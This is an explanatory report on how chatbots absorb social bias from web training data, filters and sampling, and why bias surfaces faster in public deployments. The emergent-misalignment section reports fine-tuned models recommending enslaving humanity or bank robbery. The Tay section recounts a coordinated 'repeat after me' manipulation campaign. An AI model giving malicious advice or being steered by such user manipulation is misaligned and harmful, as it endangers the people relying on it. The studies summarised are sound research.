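# How chatbots pick up social bias from training data, and why it is noticed sooner in public than in commercial use

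## Chatbots, social bias and who sees the replies

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, in writing or by voice. Most chatbots now learn to do this from very large collections of text written by people, and those collections contain prejudices. A chatbot sometimes repeats these prejudices as open abuse, and sometimes treats people unequally in a way that can't be detected from any single reply, for instance by drafting slightly less warm references for applicants with foreign names. This report examines the claim that people notice such faults quickly where many of them can see the replies, but may miss them for a long time where a business uses the chatbot and only a customer or an employee reads what it writes.

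### How a chatbot produces a reply

*Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes rule-based chatbots, which reply from a script, from retrieval-based chatbots, which retrieve an existing sentence, and LLM-based chatbots, which use a large language model to generate a new sentence word by word.

A rule-based chatbot searches the user's message for keywords and returns the reply its developers wrote for that case. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1966, used this method to imitate a psychotherapist, largely by repeating the user's own words. A retrieval-based chatbot also gives ready-made answers, but uses machine learning to choose the one that best fits the message. A language model uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for every word that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text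 and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The reply may contain sentences that nobody has written before and no developer has read.

Xue and colleagues rate the level of bias as low for scripts and retrieval and high for language models, because people can manage answers that exist in advance. That holds only if somebody has checked the stored answers. Microsoft's XiaoIce, a companion chatbot launched in China in 2014, combined all three methods. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2018) describes where its sentences came from. One store held exchanges from social networks, forums and news comments, together with XiaoIce's own conversations with users, which by May 2018 came to more than 30 billion pairs of message and reply. For each message, the system fetched up to 400 candidates from this store and up to 400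 from a second store of sentences from lectures and news articles, and generated up to 20 more word by word. It then ranked them all and chose at random among the high scorers. If it found nothing suitable, or if the user's message contained improper content, it used a line written by human editors. Some 70% of its replies came from its own past conversations. Microsoft filtered the store for inappropriate content, but no staff could read 30 billion exchanges, so a retrieval system on this scale can pick up its users' prejudices much as a language model can.

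Relying on stored sentences made sense in 2018. On a scale from 0 to 2, human judges gave retrieval alone an average of 0.87, generation alone 0.40, and the combination 1.09. Language models have since improved greatly, and generation is now the normal method.

A chatbot of this kind gets its behaviour in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In *post-training*, developers train it further on examples and ratings that teach it how to behave as an assistant, including what to refuse. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021; "E2E" stands for end-to-end) describes an early form of this sequence, in which developers first trained models on large amounts of conversation from sites such as Twitter and Reddit, then on smaller, curated sets that taught particular conversational skills.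 Finally, whoever runs the chatbot (the operator) can write a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation but does not change the trained model. Even one sentence in the system prompt can affect the replies. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, used system prompts to tell models that they were running inside a company in a particular country. Some gave replies more favourable to China when that country was mainland China than when it was the United States. A reader who sees only the reply therefore cannot tell whether its slant came from training or from instructions.

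### Social bias and norm breach

*Social bias* here means a systematic difference in how a system describes or treats people according to the group they belong to. A *norm breach* is a reply that most people in the society where it appears would judge unacceptable, such as praise of genocide or a slur. People often use "offensive" and "biased" interchangeably, which causes much confusion about chatbots.

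A chatbot that calls every complaining customer an idiot breaches a norm but shows no social bias, because it insults everyone alike. A chatbot that advises women to ask for a lower starting salary than men with the same experience is biased, yet each piece of advice may be courteous and sound reasonable, and the woman who reads hers has no cause to take offence. A racial slur both breaches a norm and shows bias, as did many of the messages that Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, posted in 2016.

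Whether a reply breaches a norm also depends on what came before it and who receives it. Dinan and colleagues point out that "I agree with you!" is harmless on its own but not after a hateful statement. They also mention a chatbot that read out a news story and told its listener that Santa Claus was definitely dead, which is a problem only if the listener is a child.

Norms also differ between countries, and the removal of two Chinese chatbots in 2017 is a clear example. That March, Tencent's messaging service QQ, which had more than 800 million users, introduced BabyQ, from the Beijing firm Turing Robot, and XiaoBing, the Chinese name for XiaoIce. Tencent removed both after users shared conversations on social media, according to ABC News in *Rogue chatbots taken offline in China* (2017). A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, says that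 the first Chinese news of the removal appeared on 30 July and that the bots had been available in some QQ group chats.

The best supported of the offending replies is BabyQ's answer of no when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Hincks, in *Chinese Firm Reins in Rogue Chatbots After Unpatriotic Chatter*, cites a report that a test version on Turing Robot's own website still answered that way after the removal. Li and Jourdan (2017), in *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas*, write that when Reuters journalists tried the website on Friday 4 August, the chatbot suggested changing the topic instead. The evidence for other replies is screenshots. Reuters could not verify one in which a bot responded to the slogan "Long live the Communist Party!" by asking how long such a corrupt system could live. Most outlets credit XiaoBing with the remark that its dream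 was to go to America, but Radio Free Asia, in *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party*, credits BabyQ.

It is also unclear who wanted the bots removed. Tencent said only that independent companies provided the service and that it was making adjustments. Liu's *'My China Dream is moving to the United States'* describes BabyQ as a joint development of Turing Robot and Tencent, which seems to conflict with that statement. Liu could not establish whether Tencent had acted on a government order or censored itself. An analyst at the consultancy Forrester blamed the bots' replies on machine learning that picks up whatever is on the internet. This explanation fits what Microsoft's engineers later published about XiaoBing's stores of forum posts and user chats, but it is a guess for BabyQ.

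The reply treats no social group differently from another, so it shows no social bias in the sense used here. A chatbot saying that it does not love the governing party would surprise nobody in most countries. In China it breached a norm, although the norm may have been the authorities' more than the public's, since one Tencent user told Radio Free Asia that the removal surprised him. Chinese law later addressed political content and discrimination separately. In Article 4 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), one clause bans content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, and another requires providers to take measures against discrimination by race, ethnicity, faith, sex, age and other characteristics.

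The political norms have not produced uniform replies. When Ozerov asked a current Chinese model, GLM-5.3 Flash, whether China violates human rights, its answer began with "Yes". Most models in that study, including American ones, gave replies more favourable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese than in English, though the gap was much larger in the Chinese models. Two people who ask the same chatbot the same question in different languages may therefore get different answers, and neither will know unless they compare.

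### Overt and covert bias

Bias is *overt* when a reader can recognise it in a single reply, and *covert* when recognising it requires comparing the replies that similar people received. For example, when two people ask about the same flat, a letting agency's chatbot might offer one a viewing time and ask the other for proof of income. Either reply would be normal by itself. Testers usually look for such differences with a *paired test*, in which they send two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a first name, and compare the replies. A chatbot that generates text may answer even the same question differently on two occasions, so testers need many pairs to separate a pattern from chance.

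Official bodies had seen the difficulty before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In September 2021, France's National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (CNPEN) adopted the opinion *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents*, which the prime minister had requested. Most chatbots at that time followed strategies set by their developers, and the committee noted that commercial systems that kept learning from use were still quite rare. It nevertheless saw bias as a major source of discrimination, for example against people applying for a job or for housing. The committee reasoned that a system will keep reproducing a bias unless it has a component to offset it, and that someone must already know about the bias to build that component, but it cautioned that "we may not know all the biases in advance".

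One of its examples is a recruitment chatbot that adapts as it interviews people. The chatbot may treat early candidates worse than later ones, because data from the early candidates have changed its parameters by the time the later ones arrive. This bias is almost entirely covert, since no candidate could discover it from their own interview.

In its recommendation on manipulation and threats, CNPEN asked that users be able to flag unwanted expressions so that developers could correct the system. Flagging works for problems a user can see. The committee also called for quantitative indicators of bias, which go further because they can compare thousands of replies that no one person would read together. In the same opinion, it warned that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could not systematically filter out racist, sexist and hateful output. It also cited Tay as a chatbot that had learned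 racist remarks from its users. The opinion dates Tay to April 2016, but Microsoft launched and withdrew it in March.

### Where the replies appear

The same language model can power a social media account, a chat website, an insurer's help desk and a tool for sorting job applications, but each has a different audience.

| Setting | Who sees a reply | Can an outsider reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
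| Posts on a public feed | Anyone who reads the feed | Usually, by sending the account the same message |
| One-to-one chat open to anyone | The user, and anyone who receives a screenshot | Usually, by asking the same question |
| Customer service | The customer, and staff who read the records | Sometimes, but often only with an account, an order or a claim |
| Use by staff inside a firm | Employees, and often not the person the reply is about | Rarely |

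A *public setting* is a deployment in which people other than the user can see the replies or easily reproduce them. A *commercial setting* is a deployment inside a business service or process, where only the customer or the staff see the replies. The labels are loose because many public chatbots are commercial products, such as Grok, which answers users on the social network X, and Tay, which Microsoft made. The distinction depends on who can see the replies and compare them, not on who owns the chatbot. Some deployments fall in between. A shop's help chat on an open website is part of a business service, but anyone can question it. The QQ bots worked in group chats, where a handful of people saw each reply and any of them could pass it on.

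Chatbots were already common in private settings when CNPEN wrote, and it listed human resources, customer support, banking and insurance among the fields using them. It also observed that an insult people tolerate in private may be embarrassing when a chatbot says it in public. China's Interim Measures make a similar distinction between public and private use. They cover services to the public and require providers to open channels for complaints, but they exempt companies that use the technology without offering it to the public. If an employee sorts a job applicant's file with an internal tool, the applicant may have protection under other laws but has no complaint channel under these Measures. Even with a channel, the applicant would need to know that there was something to complain about.

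Slanted text can also leave a private setting without anyone noticing the slant. Ozerov found that during routine tasks, some models inserted official Chinese terminology implying that Taiwan is part of China, and warned that such wording can enter a user's work if nobody reviews it. This slant is political rather than social, but a stereotype in a draft job advertisement could go out unnoticed in the same way.

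### What might make the difference

*Time to detection* is the time from when a defect first appears in use until someone able to report or correct it recognizes it. The claim is that it is shorter in public settings than in commercial ones. The difference may depend on who sees a reply, whether others can reproduce it, whether one reply is enough to show the fault, and who has a motive to report it.

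The more people see a chatbot's replies, the more likely it is that one of them will recognise a fault. If others can reproduce a reply, they can also confirm a doubtful screenshot. Reuters could not verify some of the images from QQ, but its journalists could question BabyQ themselves on the developer's website. A customer who receives a strange reply about a mortgage can show it to a friend, but the friend cannot easily get the bank's chatbot to produce another.

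Whether a single reply is enough to reveal bias depends more on the kind of bias than on the setting. One angry customer with a phone can expose an overt slur from a customer service bot. Covert bias in a chatbot with millions of users may last as long as covert bias at an insurer, because each user sees only their own replies and can't compare them with the replies other people get. Comparing famous public slurs with hidden unequal treatment in business therefore varies both the kind of bias and the audience, so it can't show that the audience alone explains the difference.

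People also have more reason to publicize bias in a public chatbot than in a commercial one. A user who catches a famous chatbot saying something outrageous gains an audience, and a journalist gains a story. In commercial use, a customer mostly wants a refund, an employee with a usable draft wants to finish the job, and the firm that bought the system may not be eager to learn that it has been treating its customers unequally.

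All four factors made biased replies from the QQ bots easier to discover: several people could see a reply, outsiders could repeat the question, a one-word answer was enough, and users enjoyed sharing it. Even so, the bots had been running since March when news of their removal appeared at the end of July. It is not clear from the reports when the first offending reply appeared, so detection could have taken anywhere from a few hours to nearly five months.

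## How bias passes from training text into replies

How a chatbot acquired a bias partly determines whether the bias shows in a single reply or only across many. For most chatbots, the process starts when developers collect web pages, filter them and use them for pretraining, and it ends when a rule picks each word of a reply. A bias can enter, grow or shrink at any of these steps.

### What developers collect

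Google trained its T5 language model on C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large collection of English web text. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined where that text came from. Its source was the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The snapshot contained about 1.1 billion English documents.

In a sample of 175,000 addresses from the finished corpus, 51.3% of the pages were on servers in the United States. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Many sites rent servers abroad, so server location is a rough guide to where a page was written, but hosting alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The largest source was Google's patent site, which includes machine translations of foreign patents. Wikipedia and large newspapers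 also ranked near the top.

A corpus like this weights people by how much they publish, unlike a survey of what people think. Someone who publishes a thousand pages counts a thousand times as much as someone who publishes one, and people who write nothing online don't count. Much of the text that describes a group may therefore come from outside it.

### What filters remove

Raw web text contains a lot of pornography, abuse and gibberish, so developers have good reason to filter it. C4's filters dropped very short lines, lines without closing punctuation, documents of fewer than five sentences and anything a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. They also dropped every document containing any entry from a public list of obscene words. The word list alone cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million. This removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text,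 probably because a long document is more likely to contain a listed word.

A filter that uses a list of banned words can't distinguish a health leaflet from pornography if both contain the same banned word. Dodge and colleagues found that the word list they studied disproportionately removed documents in African American English and documents discussing LGBTQ+ identities. The removed documents included some about LGBTQ+ people that were neither sexual nor offensive, according to a summary of the research in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.

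Later counts suggest that the effect was uneven. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to search 12 training corpora for African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It labelled 447,032 documents in C4 before the word list was applied and 280,604 afterwards, a loss of 37%, compared with 8% for documents in general. But the classifier was unreliable. Three native speakers who checked a sample recognised features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts, and many of the rest were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Some of the lost documents were probably song lyrics containing swearing.

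Even with these false positives, the labelled share was very small in every corpus, at 0.18% of documents in the least filtered one and 0.0009% in one restricted to educational text. Most of the 16 automatic filters that Deas and colleagues tested were also more likely to keep mainstream English than African American Language. "Quality" filters can also favour a social class. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites research finding that the filter used for GPT-3 more often gave high scores to text from larger, urban schools in wealthier areas.

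Removing harmless text can make the remainder more hostile. In an invented example, 100 documents mention a minority, 60 neutral and 40 hostile. If a word list removes 30 of the neutral ones because they discuss sexuality or quote slang, but only 5 of the hostile ones because most contain no swearing, the hostile share rises from 40% to 54%. A filter that checks only for listed words does nothing to prevent this.

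### What next-word training rewards

During pretraining, the model reads a passage from the corpus, gives a probability *q* to every word that might come next, and receives a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The average penalty over all *N* words of the training text is the *cross-entropy*:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log q(actual next word | preceding words)

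The penalty is zero if the model gave the actual word a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability gets closer to zero. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make L as small as possible.

Now take a phrase that occurs many times in the corpus, and let *p*(w) be the share of cases in which the word w follows it. The average penalty for that phrase is

−Σ p(w) log q(w) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

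The first term, H(p), is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next word is and does not depend on the model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p* for every word. The penalty is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in its data exactly.

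Suppose "she" follows a phrase about a nurse 80% of the time in the training text, and "he" follows it 20% of the time. If the model gives "she" a probability of *q*, its average penalty is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q). The penalty is smallest when 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.8 and a penalty of 0.50. The penalty would be 0.69 for a model that gave the two pronouns equal probability, and 0.93 for one that gave "she" a probability of 99%. Training would move both models towards 80/20.

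The formula does not distinguish fact from prejudice. The penalty is the same whether the 80% reflects how many nurses are women or how many writers assume that they are. Real models only approximate this result. Most long phrases occur once or never in the training text, so a model has to generalize from similar phrases, and it can carry over stereotypes when it does.

### How picking a word can amplify a bias

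Many programs draw each word at random from the model's probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called *temperature*, T:

q_T(w) = q(w)^(1/T) / Σ q(v)^(1/T)

The sum runs over every word v that could come next. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same, and at lower temperatures the more likely words become even more likely. At 0.5 the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the nurse example, 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to about 94% and 6%. A program can also always choose the most likely word instead of drawing one at random.

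| How the program picks the pronoun | "She" in 1,000 replies | "He" in 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 (same as the training text) | 800 | 200 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 941 | 59 |
| Always the likeliest word | 1,000 | 0 |

The way a chatbot picks each word can therefore amplify a bias that training only copied. The amplification is greatest when the preference is slight. If the training text had 51% "she" and 49% "he", a program that always picked the likeliest word would write "she" every time. An operator who wants consistent answers, as a help desk might, has a reason to use a low temperature, which makes the program favor likelier words. No customer would find it odd that a single reply called a nurse "she".

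A model can also exaggerate the bias in its data before anyone sets a temperature. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites work on image-labelling systems that showed more gender bias than the pictures they learned from. Post-training changes the probabilities again, and not always towards the real proportions. Gadhia's *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found that each later training stage made the open model OLMo 3 more likely to assume that a worker in a story was a woman.

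### Early evidence from word associations

Researchers could measure what programs learned from text well before chatbots wrote fluently. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan borrowed a method from psychology, the Implicit Association Test, for their paper *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. People taking that test sort words into categories by pressing one of two keys as fast as they can. Most are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. Psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of how strongly people associate the categories.

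In place of people, Caliskan and colleagues tested word vectors from a program called GloVe. It represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, calculated from the other words that appear within ten words of it, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The vectors came from 840 billion words of web text. The researchers measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For each word w they calculated

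s(w) = average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words

They then took the average of s for one set of words, such as flowers, subtracted the average for another, such as insects, and divided the difference by the standard deviation of s across both sets. This gives an effect size, which can be at most 2. By convention, 0.8 is considered large.

| Comparison | Effect size in people | Effect size in word vectors |
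|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, with pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American and African American names, with pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male and female names, with career and family words | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics and arts, with male and female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |

The two columns aren't on the same scale, because one describes variation among people and the other variation among words, but the direction matched in every test the researchers tried. They also used names from a field experiment in which economists sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview, and in the word vectors those names were also closer to pleasant words.

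Some of what the vectors contained was accurate. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job title's association with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that job who were women. The program got both this useful information about the labour market and its bias toward some people's names from the same statistics, and no step in the calculation separates the two.

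The test measures only relative closeness, so it is easy to read too much into its results. Caliskan and colleagues reported an effect size of 1.21 favouring young people's names over old people's. *ML-EAT* (2024) examined the underlying cosine similarities and found that both sets of names were closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. The 2017 results also could not show how a chatbot would treat anyone, because the test was run on word vectors. They did show that a program can pick up a prejudice from ordinary web pages, without specially hateful text.

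### Stereotypes in language models

Dodge and colleagues compared a language model's answers with its training text. They gave UnifiedQA, a question-answering model based on T5, 294,000 questions that each made it choose between members of two ethnic groups. One asked whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman taking the same class was a bad driver, and gave no evidence either way. Of 15 groups, "Jewish" was among those the model treated most favourably and "Arab" among those it treated least favourably.

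The researchers then counted the emotionally loaded words that appeared in the same paragraph as each term in C4. Of the words near "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in C4's *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera, so the mix of sources mattered. This is a correlation for one pair of groups, and UnifiedQA had further training after C4. Still, the evidence is stronger than for most claims that bias comes from training data, because the researchers could inspect the text.

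A favourable score of this kind can coexist with an old prejudice. In *From Myth to Model*, published in *American Psychologist* in 2026, the Israeli researchers Michael Gilead and Gal Gutman looked for a stereotype of Jews that a chatbot would be unlikely to state outright. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo produce 252 names for Americans aged 18 to 80, half of them Jewish. Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026) mentions only male names, but The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes* mentions male and female names. One man and one woman per group for each of the 63 ages would make 252.

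For each name, the model chose a home, a job, three good traits, three bad traits and a set of values, then wrote a biography of about 100 words. The researchers deleted the names and all references to religion. GPT-4 Turbo, the Chinese model DeepSeek and 378 people then rated the anonymous characters on dozens of qualities, according to The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*.

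The characters who had started with Jewish names came out as more intelligent, efficient, assertive and privileged, but also as more domineering and obsessive, less warm and less likeable. Human raters saw the same pattern, and it appeared again with DeepSeek and the French model Mistral. When the researchers asked for famous fictional characters with matching traits, the "Jewish" profile produced Walter White, Michael Corleone and Hannibal Lecter, while the other produced Charlie Brown, Bilbo Baggins and Marge Simpson (Jeffay, 2026, *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*).

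This is a clear example of covert bias. In one biography, Zachary Oppenheimer, 52, is a sharp-minded financial analyst who struggles with the personal toll of success. In another, Curtis Stewart, also 52, brings history to life and supports the people around him. Neither biography would seem objectionable on its own. The stereotype appears only in the averages, and counting positive words might not reveal it, since "intelligent" and "successful" are compliments.

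The design has weaknesses. The researchers prompted the model to act as a novelist skilled at fitting names to characters, which invites typecasting. The biographies still included jobs, so some raters may have been reacting to a job such as financial analyst. Finally, the researchers told three models that the study was about prejudice and asked which social groups people associate with the traits. All three answered Jews, but the question was a strong hint. The researchers also could not examine GPT-4 Turbo's training data. Their case for it as the source rests on how closely the profile resembles a stereotype centuries older than the model, which is plausible but indirect. The ratings also concern invented characters, and a chatbot might not treat a real customer named Katz any differently.

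### Offensive answers from inoffensive data

In the cases so far, the bias in the replies has resembled something in the training text. In *emergent misalignment*, it doesn't have to resemble anything in the last batch of training data. This can happen when developers *fine-tune* a model, meaning they train a finished model further on a small set of examples, and the examples are faulty in one narrow way. In the original experiment, which Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025, the examples answered programming requests with code that contained security holes. The model then recommended enslaving humanity in conversations unrelated to programming.

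In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice instead of bad code. They generated 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Then they fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked them 44 unrelated questions. The copies trained on correct advice behaved normally, but all those trained on wrong advice sometimes gave malicious or criminal answers. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

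Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured how often four smaller open models gave misaligned answers. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. The dataset's creators had already removed anything overtly harmful. Each model then answered eight open-ended questions 30 times. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after fine-tuning on sound answers in the same subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found similar rates, from 26.8% to 34.5%, after fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports examples.

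Wang and colleagues attribute this to the characters a model learns to imitate in pretraining. Novels, forums and scripts are full of villains and cynics, and a model must represent how they talk to predict their lines well. When every fine-tuning example contains harmful advice, the easiest way to reduce the model's prediction error may be to make it speak like someone who gives harmful advice, and such a character has other bad habits too. The researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the normal model malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

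These tests mostly measure norm breaches rather than social bias, but the two can occur together. In one model that Vetter and colleagues studied, misalignment rose most when they strengthened an internal pattern they labelled "Prescriptive Gender Morality", which led the model to lay down rules about how men and women should behave.

A chatbot can give bad replies even if its fine-tuning data contains no bad opinions. A firm could adapt a chatbot on thousands of old support answers, find no slur or insult in any of them, and still get an abusive chatbot because many of the answers were wrong. The risk depends on how much of the data is faulty and what else is in it. In the OpenAI experiments, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, but with code it appeared only at 75%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models fine-tuned on half faulty advice and half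 ordinary chat, only one of which became clearly misaligned. The damage can also be easy to undo. In GPT-4o, 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it.

The original web text may still be partly responsible for the effect. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful patterns, and found stories about villains and domination, fan pages about fictional characters, and angry opinion posts. Fine-tuning on such documents, either as they were or rewritten as questions and answers, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and about a third of the output in that run was incoherent. When another language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, the rate reached about 11% with little incoherence. The researchers could not tell whether the question-and-answer form or something in machine-written prose made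 the difference.

### Tracing a reply to its data

If a chatbot repeats a long and unusual passage word for word, a search of the training text may identify the source. Biased replies are rarely this easy to trace. A phrase such as "The nurse said she" could be influenced by millions of sentences in the training text, and also by post-training, the system prompt and the sampling temperature.

Researchers can estimate the contribution of individual documents with *influence functions*. These approximate how much the probability of a given reply would change if a given training example had counted for slightly more or less, without retraining the model. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) applied one to a stereotyped reply from dolly-v2-3b, a small model whose training data are public, and listed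 the pretraining examples estimated to have influenced it most. The paper used about 0.33% of the pretraining data to fit part of the approximation. The listed examples are only possible causes of the reply. Other methods may rank the documents differently, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

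To prove that particular training text causes a bias, researchers would have to change or remove that text, retrain the model with everything else the same, and compare the two models over many replies. They would need to repeat the training, since two runs can differ by chance, and ideally remove an equal amount of unrelated text as a control. This takes little computing for word vectors. *Gender bias, social bias, and representation*, a study of Bollywood and Hollywood films, describes a version in which the researchers swapped gendered pronouns at random throughout their text, trained new vectors and measured the bias again. The computing needed rises quickly for language models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU hours to check its attributions by retraining. Vetter and colleagues did not have the resources to test their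 web documents by adding them to pretraining or taking them out.

Even a perfect experiment could not show whether the training text caused a particular reply, only how much it changed the rate of such replies. Suppose balancing the text about nurses lowered the share of replies that use "she" from 80% to 50%. Out of every 100 replies, the original model would use "she" in about 80 and the balanced model in about 50, but nobody could tell which 30 of the 80 the imbalance had caused.

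Outsiders usually can't test directly how training text biases a chatbot's replies, because the companies behind the best-known chatbots don't publish that text. They can still rule out other explanations for a bias. A tester with direct access to a model can ask the same question in new conversations, with no system prompt or web search, often enough to discount chance. A bias that persists under those conditions probably came from training, though the tester won't know whether it came from the web pages, the fine-tuning examples or the later ratings.

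## Chatbots that took their replies from users' messages: Tay, Zo and Lee Luda

People outside the company can't trace most chatbots' biased replies to the text they came from. Tay, Zo and Lee Luda are partial exceptions because much of their language came from ordinary users' messages, and outsiders know roughly which ones. Microsoft's Tay kept learning from tweets after its launch, so users could change its behaviour within hours. Microsoft later released Zo, which drew on public conversations and some private ones. The South Korean start-up Scatter Lab then released Lee Luda, which answered with sentences copied from private chats.

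### Tay on Twitter

Microsoft's research division and Bing team launched Tay on 23 March 2016. Tay had the persona of a 19-year-old American girl and the slogan "the AI with zero chill". People could tweet at it or send it direct messages, and it wrote captions for photos they sent. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that started with public data and material from improvisational comedians, added every new conversation to its database, and then trained on the expanded data. This description comes from outside Microsoft. When BuzzFeed News asked the company how Tay worked, it replied that the technology was "part of the special sauce".

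Tay gained more than 50,000 followers within a day and posted more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours. That is about 100 tweets a minute, far too many for any team to check before posting.

Users soon worked out that Tay was learning from them, and some began sending it racist and sexist messages. By the next day Tay was posting that it hated feminists and that Hitler had been right. Rivas and colleagues write that it went from liking humans to hating everybody "in minutes", but their examples suggest a slower change. The friendly tweet is stamped 8:32 p.m. on 23 March, and the one about hating everybody is stamped 8:59 a.m. the next day. The tweet praising Hitler followed at 11:45 a.m. If all the stamps are in the same time zone, it came at least 15 hours and 13 minutes after the launch, so probably less than an hour before Microsoft took the account offline. Other offensive tweets may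 have appeared earlier.

Tay's tweets were public, and journalists were writing about them on 24 March. Microsoft first deleted individual tweets and then suspended the account.

### Echoes and answers

Many of Tay's offensive tweets repeated what users had told it to say. If a user wrote "repeat after me" and then a sentence, Tay posted the sentence. Rivas and colleagues call this a feature and add that Tay also learned the phrases it repeated, but outsiders don't know whether Microsoft built the function in or Tay learned to do it from conversation. These tweets don't show what was in the training data, because users chose the words. They still breached a norm, because anyone who came across them saw a Microsoft chatbot posting abuse.

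Tay also posted tweets that no user had dictated, so something in its data or its method of choosing words must have produced them. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up". It captioned a photo of a Nazi leader "swag alert", and it posted that Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, was not a real woman.

The most obvious possible sources of Tay's Holocaust denial are the messages it absorbed on the day of its launch and the text Microsoft had collected beforehand. To find out which was responsible, a researcher would need a copy of Tay as it was that morning, which outsiders don't have. If that copy also denied the Holocaust, the later tweets could not have caused the denial.

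Tay's answer that the Holocaust "was made up" may not have come from a Holocaust denier. Press reports described Tay as similar to XiaoIce or based on it, and XiaoIce took most of its replies from a store of old exchanges. "It was made up" is a normal thing to say about a rumour or a television plot, so a system like XiaoIce could have retrieved the sentence because it often follows questions about whether something happened. It is uncertain whether Tay retrieved replies this way.

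Some of Tay's words may have come from Microsoft's staff. Tay gave several almost identical replies condemning Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, and a *Washington Post* reporter suspected that staff had started editing its tweets. Some users protested under the hashtag #JusticeForTay. Rivas and colleagues treat the editing as fact, but the evidence was the similarity of the replies, which a prepared answer to a sensitive topic would also explain.

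Tay therefore illustrates what happens when a chatbot learns from strangers without any check on what it learns. It is poor evidence that ordinary web text makes a chatbot racist, although people often cite it as proof.

### The coordinated attack

Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, wrote on 25 March that the company was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. Lee said the team had built in a lot of filtering, studied how diverse groups of users got on with Tay and stress-tested it under various conditions.

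People probably organised the attack. BuzzFeed News attributed much of Tay's behaviour to a campaign on 4chan and 8chan, two lightly moderated message boards where people conspired to make it repeat racist views. Critics replied that Microsoft should have expected such an attack. Twitter's chief executive, Dick Costolo, had admitted in 2015 that the company was bad at dealing with abuse. Motherboard wrote that Microsoft seemed to have completely missed how much abusive language there was on Twitter.

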